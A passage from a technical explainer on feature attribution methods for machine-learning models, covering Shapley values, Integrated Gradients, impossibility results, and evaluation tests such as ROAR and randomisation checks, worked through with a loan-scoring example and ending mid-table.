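A line that fits a model well in one neighbourhood may fit badly in another. The saturated penalty from earlier, for example, reaches 1 after a month and stays there. For a customer who is two months late, the gradient is zero. A line with that slope is correct for small changes in lateness, but it also predicts a penalty of 1 for a punctual customer, who pays nothing. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope, ½ per month. A line with that slope predicts the punctual customer's penalty correctly, but it predicts 0.75 for someone a month and a half late, who pays 1.

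Between zero and two months, even the best straight line is off by ¼ somewhere. Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error the best simple model makes over all inputs. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the proof builds the bad neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, and a user may have no interest in that input.

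Their experiments used neural networks that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, the prediction changed least for LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added noise, it changed least for SmoothGrad and the gradient. The COMPAS results show a similar split, in which the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which agreed with each other.

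Han and colleagues also propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model when the model is linear. For the second lender's score, 3u + 2d − 4j, the gradient returns the coefficients (3, 2, −4), while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value return (6, 6, −4), the coefficients multiplied by the applicant's values. They therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features.

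I don't think this rule is neutral, because it assumes a particular question. If an applicant asks how many points her debt added, the answer is 6. If she asks how many points another month's income worth of debt would add, the answer is 2, and the rule assumes she is asking this second question. Han and colleagues note that a small change to the error measure would let Integrated Gradients recover the coefficients.

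The account also excludes DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Because it always sets absent features to zero, it can't settle the dispute between marginal and conditional values.

### Finding out what a conflict means

Sarpong and Commey suggest four steps for investigating a conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
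3. Measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the earlier steps leave it unexplained.

They go too far in saying that conflicts between methods with different settings reflect the settings and not the model. With a zero baseline, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give (6, 6, −4) for the second lender's linear score. The three methods disagree for the first lender because its formula multiplies debt by squared lateness. If they conflict on a common baseline, the model isn't simply adding up its features.

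*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. Developers can then choose how much disagreement to accept. But this changes the model, so agreement afterwards does not show which explanation of the original model was right.

To make the settings visible, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

| Part | What a study should report |
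|---|---|
| Question | the model and the output explained; the features and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling before display; the baseline |
| Method | the value function or neighbourhood; the path or sampling design; the axioms satisfied; the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error |
| Evidence | a test with randomised weights or labels; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failure modes |

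They present it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Much of it can be filled in briefly. For our applicant, we could write "Shapley values of the raw score for three table columns, with absent features set to zero and all eight sets evaluated." A reader who gets (6, 5, −4) would know which choices to compare with their own.

### When retraining changes the ranking

A feature ranking can also change when a developer keeps the same attribution method but retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed.

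In our table with two identical columns, one training run might produce the model f = x₁ and the next f = x₂. The two models make identical predictions, but marginal Shapley values rank x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other. Each ranking correctly describes its own model, so the difference comes from the models rather than from a conflict between methods.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties, not that the attributions add up to the prediction. The proof assumes that training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes with retraining, and the only stable alternative is to report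 a tie.

They also report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These are global rankings, typically based on the average size of each feature's SHAP values, rather than attributions for one person. The 68% is the share of datasets affected, not the share of feature pairs that switch places. The researchers regard it as a lower bound because they estimate that their survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their 10% threshold. But public datasets are not a random sample of those that lenders and hospitals use, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

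The paper is a preprint from three independent researchers. A proof checker has verified that its 305 theorems and lemmas follow from 16 stated axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. The basic impossibility needs only the assumption about opposite orders, but the numerical bounds need further axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it, for example how many splits in a collection of trees involve it. Under such assumptions, gradient-boosted trees, which are trained one after another, overweight one of two equally useful features by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, the favoured feature looks about 2.8 times as important as the other. The researchers found that this formula needed an empirical correction.

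Their remedy, DASH, trains several models and averages their SHAP values. The number of models needed to separate two features is 2.71 × σ²/Δ², rounded up, where Δ is the average gap in importance and σ is how much the gap varies between training runs. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If Δ is zero, no number of models can separate the features, and they should be reported as tied. In their tests, using 25 or more models brought the rate of switched rankings below 1%.

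An average of feature attributions over 25 models is useful to a lender who wants to know which features carry information about default, but it does not describe the one model that scored our applicant. That model may rely on her income and hardly use her debts.

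## What does an attribution tell you about how the model behaves?

Even when an attribution is exact and everyone accepts the method and the baseline, a loan officer can misread it. A +6 beside an applicant's debts doesn't necessarily mean that more debt would raise the score further, and a 0 beside another feature doesn't necessarily mean that the feature doesn't matter.

### Misreading signs and zeros

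Suppose a model has one feature, t, and outputs f(t) = t(4 − t), and we want to explain its output at t = 3 relative to a baseline of t = 0. The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so any complete method must give t, the only feature, an attribution of +3. But the slope at t = 3 is 4 − 2t = −2, so raising t lowers the output, which reaches 0 at t = 4. The signs differ because the attribution measures the total change from t = 0 to t = 3, while the output peaks at t = 2 and is already falling at t = 3.

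An attribution of zero can be misleading. Suppose we use the loan score f = u²d − 4j to compare our applicant (u = 2, d = 3, j = 1) with a customer who is equally late, owes one month's income and has just started work (u = 2, d = 1, j = 0). Their scores are 8 and 4. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give (0, 8, −4) for lateness, debt and years in the job. Lateness gets zero because the two customers don't differ in it. Yet the score's slope in lateness is 12 points per month at the applicant's values, and another month of lateness would raise her score from 8 to 23.

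Researchers make this mistake too. In an example cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility criteria for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of criteria, so a criterion that raises the result in some combinations and lowers it in others can also have a value near zero.

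### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, unless the user knows more about the model, such errors are unavoidable for the large group of methods that are both complete and linear. If the baseline is a set of inputs, completeness uses the average prediction over that set. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. The linearity axiom for Integrated Gradients instead concerns sums of any two models.

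When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, only one attribution satisfies both properties: aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. The formula does not include the slope of fⱼ.

The theorem also has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary by some distance δ on either side of its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition when the behaviour consists of straight pieces.

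Now suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near x. She sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including one that involves chance. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "rises" across all the models that do rise in the specified way. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" across all the models that fall in the specified way. They prove that

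specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than these. The same is true of any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

Four one-feature models, explained at t = 3 with a baseline of 0, show the idea of the proof:

| Model | Behaviour near t = 3 | f(3) | f(0) | Attribution |
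|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | rises | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the smaller of 1.5t and 3 | constant | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| t(4 − t) | falls | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the larger of t and 10 − 4t | rises | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Someone who sees only the 3 can't tell the first three models apart. The first and last models are identical near t = 3, but their attributions have opposite signs. In general, we can hold a model fixed near x and change it elsewhere until its average over the baseline produces any attribution we like.

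The theorem's main examples, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear, so the theorem does not prove that no method can be both, as people sometimes claim. It also doesn't imply that every attribution misleads. A user who knows that the model is linear, for instance, can recover its behaviour exactly.

These failures occur near the explained input, unlike those in the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. But this is still a worst-case result, and a trained network may be better behaved.

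Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. They consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and claim that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 contradicts the slope in at least a quarter of them. Their stated condition, that xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline, does not guarantee this. Even in this small class of models, how often the sign contradicts the slope depends heavily on the baseline. For n = 2, the share is 31% if the baseline values are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, but only about 1% if the baseline is the single value 0.87.

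The plain gradient does better on very local questions. According to the paper, it can determine perfectly whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. This also requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change, which the paper's statement omits. For example, the functions 0 and Kt² both have zero slope at t = 0, but for a large enough K the second changes a great deal within any fixed distance.

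### Tests on trained networks

To see whether real training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network on each altered input.

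They then tested whether attributions could predict the results. One task was to say whether raising a feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The other was to identify features that changed the output unusually strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds random noise did much better on some tables but not all. On images, every method was close to chance. Moving features by 1% or by 50% gave similar results.

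The results for tabular data are more informative than those for images, because each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and few people ask what would happen if one pixel became brighter. The image tests don't show whether an attribution can predict the effect of changing a whole region.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly, by changing the feature at random and checking whether the output changes. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes by more than the feature does. If the change in output reaches 0.01 anywhere, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of feature values at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the range. Each random trial has at least a one-in-five chance of landing in that stretch, so the probability that 11 trials all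 miss it is at most 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. If the feature has no effect, no trial will show a change.

This works for one feature, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of this size more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. They claim that the method is certain to work, not that it is efficient.

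### An attribution is not advice

The same gap matters in algorithmic recourse, where an applicant wants to know what to change. Suppose our applicant has a score of 8, needs 5 or less, and sees her Shapley values for a baseline of zeros, (6, 6, −4). She might conclude that only her late payments and her debt are keeping her from passing, since her job already lowers her score. But another year in the job would lower her score to 4, which is enough to pass. Paying off debt equal to one month's income would also lower it to 4.

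An attribution describes how a person differs from the baseline, but advice has to describe what would happen if she changed something about her current situation. Advice also has to account for which changes she can make and how much money or effort they would take, and the model includes neither.

Advice must sometimes change abruptly, too. Suppose another lender refuses applicants when t(4 − t) is above 3, that is, when t is between 1 and 3. The smallest change that would get an applicant accepted is to lower t to 1 if it is just below 2, but to raise it to 3 if it is just above 2. Attributions that change only gradually with the input can't reverse that suddenly. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved that continuous methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail for recourse at such points.

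### The logic-based critique

Other critics start from logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) ask which features are enough to guarantee a prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is dropped. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

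One of their examples is a classifier with three yes-or-no features that returns x₂ if x₁ is true and x₃ otherwise. For instance, a lender might approve a short loan if the applicant's income covers it and a long loan if her savings do. Suppose the lender refuses a short loan to an applicant whose savings are sufficient but whose income is too low. The length of the loan and her income guarantee the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant, but their Shapley value is still ⅛.

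To see why, we let v(S) be the average decision over all eight possible applications that match hers on the features in S, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

| Already known | Average before adding savings | Average after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | ½ | ¾ | +¼ | ⅓ |
| short loan | ½ | ½ | 0 | ⅙ |
| income too low | ¼ | ½ | +¼ | ⅙ |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |

The weighted total is ¼ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅙ = ⅛. Her savings matter only while the length of the loan is unknown.

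The opposite error occurs when an applicant for a short loan has enough income and enough savings, and the lender approves her. The length of the loan is relevant, because together with her income it guarantees approval. But its Shapley value is zero, because learning the length raises the average from ¾ to 1 if we already know only her income and lowers it from ¾ to ½ if we already know only her savings, and these effects cancel.

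Such cases also occur in published models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. For 19.7% of the first tree's possible inputs and 16.8% of the second's, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In five models of another type, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

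Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it measures something different from relevance. Averaged over the orders in which we might learn the facts, learning about the savings raises the expected decision by ⅛. This value is also consistent with the Shapley axioms, since the dummy axiom requires a zero only for features that never change v(S). But the critics can fairly object that people advertise the method differently. Huang and Marques-Silva quote an early paper's claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero, and most readers would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained.

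The definition of relevance has its own weakness, since a single possible input can make a feature relevant, however unlikely that input is. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* defends the definition as standard in logic since the 1990s and shows that features it classes as irrelevant stay irrelevant if we accept only the smallest explanations. This shows that the definition isn't arbitrary, but doesn't explain why an average should agree with it.

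In *The Explanation Game*, the critics (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) now blame only the usual value function, not the Shapley formula. They propose a replacement similar to one used in the study of voting power, where a coalition is worth 1 if it can win and 0 if it can't. If v(S) is likewise 1 when S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the refused applicant's Shapley values become ½ for the length of the loan, ½ for her income and 0 for her savings.

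These new values show which features help to guarantee the refusal, but no longer how far each one moves the average decision. They can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva note that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for one family of logical circuits, so no fast general algorithm is likely to exist for it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* identifies families of models for which another corrected score can be computed efficiently. Researchers still disagree about Shapley values. Deng and colleagues regard the axioms as strong theoretical support for the faithfulness of Shapley values, while Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call their use in explanations a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

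### Can attributions reveal spurious features?

Developers often use attributions to look for spurious features, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, that a model should ignore. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to training images so that the models demonstrably relied on them, then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also indicated that models depended on an artefact when they did not.

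A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction is, but not which property of that area the model uses. If it highlights the background, the model may be using the blur, the colour of the grass or the absence of a person. A developer can test the effect of blur by comparing predictions on sharp and blurred copies of the image, but may never think to do so unless they already suspect it matters.

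The later experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues add some evidence against relying on attributions here, because their second task, finding features with an unusually strong effect, is part of detecting spurious ones. But they did not plant any artefacts. Other work provides evidence in favour. Deng and colleagues list reducing shortcuts in models that detect COVID-19 as a use of attribution, ContextCite exposed hidden instructions, and LIME exposed the religious-text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting".

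In each of these successes, the attribution highlighted a sentence or a word, which a person can read, recognise as out of place and delete. Deleting "Posting" from new texts and rerunning the classifier would show whether the predictions depend on it. An attribution can therefore suggest what to test, but a developer needs the rerun as evidence. Even if an attribution shows nothing suspicious, the model may still rely on spurious features.

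### Questions that an attribution does answer

An attribution is informative about the comparison that its method makes. For our applicant and a baseline of zeros, the numbers for lateness answer these questions:

| Question about lateness | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the score change if lateness changes very slightly? | gradient | 12 points per month |
| How much would the score fall if lateness were zero and nothing else changed? | occlusion | 12 points |
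| How much does lateness add on average, over all orders of adding the features? | Shapley value | 6 points |
| How much does lateness add if all three features rise from zero in step? | Integrated Gradients | 8 points |
| How much would the score fall if she were one month late instead of two? | none of these; run the model again | 9 points |

If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, the second, third and fourth questions have the same answer. The attribution then gives the exact effect of setting one feature back to its baseline value, whatever values the other features have. It doesn't give the effect of a smaller change, because each function may be curved, like t(4 − t).

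## How can an attribution be checked when no correct answer is known?

The correct attribution for a neural network's prediction is unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They work out what should happen if an attribution is faithful, then check whether it does. For example, the prediction should drop when the top-ranked features are removed. Deng and colleagues report that none of these tests is widely accepted as objective, and that different tests often lead to very different conclusions.

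### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the prediction after each removal. If the top-ranked features raise the prediction, removing them should make it fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so the prediction should rise quickly. The usual score is the area under the curve of predictions.

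For our applicant (u = 2, d = 3, j = 1), the loan score f = u²d − 4j and a baseline of zeros, three of the possible orders give these scores:

| Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| lateness, debt, job | 8, −4, −4, 0 | 0, 0, 12, 8 |
| debt, lateness, job | 8, −4, −4, 0 | 0, 0, 12, 8 |
| job, lateness, debt | 8, 12, 0, 0 | 0, −4, −4, 8 |

Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4, −4), so lateness is removed first. The Shapley values (6, 6, −4) tie lateness with debt, so either may be removed first. The scores are the same either way, because removing either feature eliminates the u²d term. The test therefore can't distinguish these two attributions from each other, or from occlusion, the gradient or gradient times input, all of which rank years in the job last. It would detect an attribution that ranked years in the job first, since the score would rise to 12 after the first removal.

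A more common objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything the network saw in training. If a network misclassifies a photograph with most of its pixels painted over, the cause may be the unfamiliar damage and not the missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

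They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so a deletion test would have rated this order as a good explanation. With retraining, accuracy held while the 12 uninformative features were removed.

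In this example, all 16 features also contain the same random disturbance, in different strengths. A linear model fitted to such data normally gives weight to the uninformative features, because it can use them to cancel the disturbance in the other four. The original model did depend on the uninformative features, so the deletion test was right about that model. Retraining showed only that a new model could work without them.

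### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
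4. Do this five times and average the results.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests an attribution by removing the pixels it ranks as most important, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution. The paper compares 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food photographs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels, at every fraction of pixels removed and on every dataset. They also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than removing random pixels.

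Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Squaring without averaging brought the basic methods only slightly above random removal, so squaring alone doesn't explain most of the gain.

Critics object that ROAR evaluates newly trained networks rather than the one the attribution describes. *GANMEX* (2020) treats deletion as a measure of one particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. This means ROAR can fail to detect a wrong attribution, as the two identical columns from the lender's table show. If the model is f = x₁, an attribution of (1, 0) is faithful and (0, 1) is wrong. But if we delete either column and retrain, the new model uses the other one, and accuracy falls to chance only when we delete both. The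 two attributions therefore get the same ROAR curve.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, they say, the reason may be redundancy, in which case accuracy should fall suddenly when more pixels are removed. This can detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which of two redundant features the original model used.

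### Does ROAR favour blurry maps?

A second objection is that the shape of the removed area affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing scattered random pixels from bird photographs with removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither method used the network to choose the pixels. At 50% removal, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered pixels missing and 28% with a rectangle missing. A network can use neighbouring pixels to fill in scattered gaps, but not to reconstruct a large missing part such as the bird's head.

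Blurring an attribution map clumps its high scores together, so it should improve the ROAR score even if the original map was poor. Song and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of map, three image collections and three levels of removal. A standard blur lowered the average accuracy, which means a better ROAR score, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads each local maximum did so in 74, although some of the differences were small. Among unfiltered maps, differences in smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

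Rong and colleagues had already proposed ROAD, a variant of ROAR, because a retrained network can pick up clues from the shape of the removed area. ROAD fills in the removed pixels differently, but the two filters still improved its scores in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons.

Other results fit this pattern. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper's own method did better than these three but slightly worse than Grad-CAM. Smoothing the method's maps eliminated that difference. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage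 over removing scattered random pixels may also come from the shape of the removed region.

Song and colleagues also argue from information theory that a filter can't add information about the network if its only input is the map, without the image or the network. A better ROAR score after filtering therefore isn't evidence that the map has become more informative. They give an extreme example with two pixels, in which the label always equals the first. A faithful attribution marks whichever pixel a given model relies on, which may be the second. A rule that marks the first pixel for every model gets a better ROAR score, even though it contains no information about any of the models.

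This argument has a limit, because processing can improve an estimate without adding information. The average of ten noisy measurements can be a better estimate than any one of them, and blurring may likewise turn noisy pixel scores into a usable map of regions. The result with random rectangles is harder to explain this way, because a random rectangle contains no information about the network.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

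Deletion and ROAR use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses the size of the attributions. The tester changes the input in some random way, adds up the attributions of the changed features and compares the sum with the actual drop in the prediction. If T is the set of removed features and the attributions are shares of the prediction, then

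infidelity = average over T of [ Σ_{i∈T} aᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without T)) ]²

A lower value is better. For our applicant, removing debt lowers the score by 12, but Integrated Gradients attributes only 4 to debt, so this removal contributes a squared error of 64. The table shows the average squared error for four attributions and three ways of changing the input. In the last column, where one feature drops to half its value, we compare the change in score with half that feature's attribution.

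| Attribution | Remove one feature | Remove each feature with probability ½ | Halve one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (8, 4, −4) | 26.7 | 20 | 13.7 |
| Shapley value (6, 6, −4) | 24 | 18 | 15 |
| LIME example (8, 8, −4) | 10.7 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Occlusion (12, 12, −4) | 0 | 36 | 3 |

Occlusion scores perfectly in the first column because its attributions are, by definition, the effects of removing one feature. It comes last in the second, where the test often removes lateness and debt together and occlusion counts their joint term twice. The Shapley value scores better than Integrated Gradients when features are removed completely but worse when they are halved, because only a partial change shows that the formula squares lateness. Infidelity can therefore distinguish attributions that a deletion test can't, but which attribution scores best depends largely on the choice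 of changes. Han and colleagues described the same neighbourhood problem for the attribution methods themselves.

The companion measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by a small amount. It is unrelated to the axiom of the same name. Low sensitivity means that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. This is reasonable to want, but a method that gave every applicant the same three numbers would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly. For the penalty that rises over the first month and then stays at 1, the gradient is correctly 1 just before the end of the month and 0 just after it.

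### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues changed the model instead of the input. Besides the test with random weights, which Guided Backpropagation failed, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. They then compared the maps for these networks with maps for networks trained on the true labels. The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance on new images, so a faithful explanation should look different for them. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction.

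The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, first reported that networks with random and learned weights produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that the similarity arose because the comparison ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels that matched the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns those pixels zero under any weights, which makes two maps look alike. When they corrected both choices, the maps from the random and the trained network were uncorrelated.

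The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without the signs of the attributions. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they dropped the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. This happened because Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the pixel values, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. The signed attributions therefore pass the test, but a heatmap of their absolute values can still mislead the viewer.

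### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task causes some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should use the digit and an untrained one also responds to it. The two networks' saliency maps may then agree even if the method is faithful to both.

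Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a second shape, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. In another, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random ones, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps, so the result shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does.

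*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems. The first is that the test gives noisy maps better scores. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, contains the covariance of their pixel values, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A program that printed new random dots for every prediction would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so the gradient's good result may partly reflect its noisiness.

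Second, randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful attribution must give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of an image network, randomised the rest and computed LRP maps. Lakes, grass and skin still had low scores, while the outline of a fish and the details of a face still stood out. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, the predictions remained correlated after the researchers randomised a layer.

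Several members of this team helped invent LRP, which does badly on the randomisation test, so they were defending their own method, as Sundararajan and Taly were. That is a reason to check their arguments, which hold up but don't cover every result. Intact lower layers can't explain why the maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same when no learned weights remained. Only the objection about the task applies to that case.

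### Cases with a partly known answer

Researchers can also build a problem in which they know which features matter. In the simplest version, a localisation score, they assume that the network relies on the object and not on the background.

Synthetic data gives more control, because the researcher decides which features determine the label. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on those features, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They avoided this problem by simulating the classifier as well as the data. This let them produce explanations that overlapped with the true region by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and they found that not every loss of correctness reduced people's understanding.

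In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) control which part of the image can affect each prediction. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and give each its own classifier, connected only to that photograph. Any attribution outside the relevant photograph must be wrong. Two opposite corners contain different photographs of the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right photograph, so a perfect map gets 1 and an evenly spread one gets ¼.

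They computed 2,000 attributions per method with two image networks, using photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect, because no gradient can flow along a missing connection. Occlusion also did well. RISE, which scores pixels by randomly masking large parts of the image, gave noisy maps for about half the grids.

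Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, although only one could affect the score. This happens because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel responds to dogs and has a value of 3 in each of the two photographs. The gradient is 1 in the photograph that can affect the score and 0 in the other, so the average over these two cells is ½, and both get 3 × ½ = 1.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, does not have this problem.

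The test can prove some attributions wrong, but Rao and colleagues note that it can't show whether an attribution within the right photograph is correct. An edge detector applied only to that photograph would get a perfect score.

They also ran the networks with their normal connections, so that all four photographs could influence every class. Gradient-based methods then spread their pixel scores almost evenly over the grid, while Grad-CAM concentrated on the correct photograph. But Grad-CAM usually explains only the last stage of a network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when applied to the same stage. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from giving Grad-CAM an easier task.

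Smoothing the pixel scores also helped here. On one network, it raised the correlation between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scores for the same images from 0.34 to 0.80. For gradient times input, smoothing helped on a network without batch normalisation (a step that recentres the values between layers), but not consistently on networks with it. The benefit of smoothing may therefore depend on the architecture.

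### How far do the tests agree?

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a second test. They replaced parts of an image with patches from a blurred copy and checked whether the prediction fell as the attributions implied. In this second test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. The table combines these results with the others in this section; a dash means the experiment did not include the method.

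| Method | Change after randomising weights | ROAR, against random pixels | Blurred patches | Disconnected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | large | worse | weak | nearly perfect |
| Integrated Gradients | large with signs, small without | worse | weak | nearly perfect |
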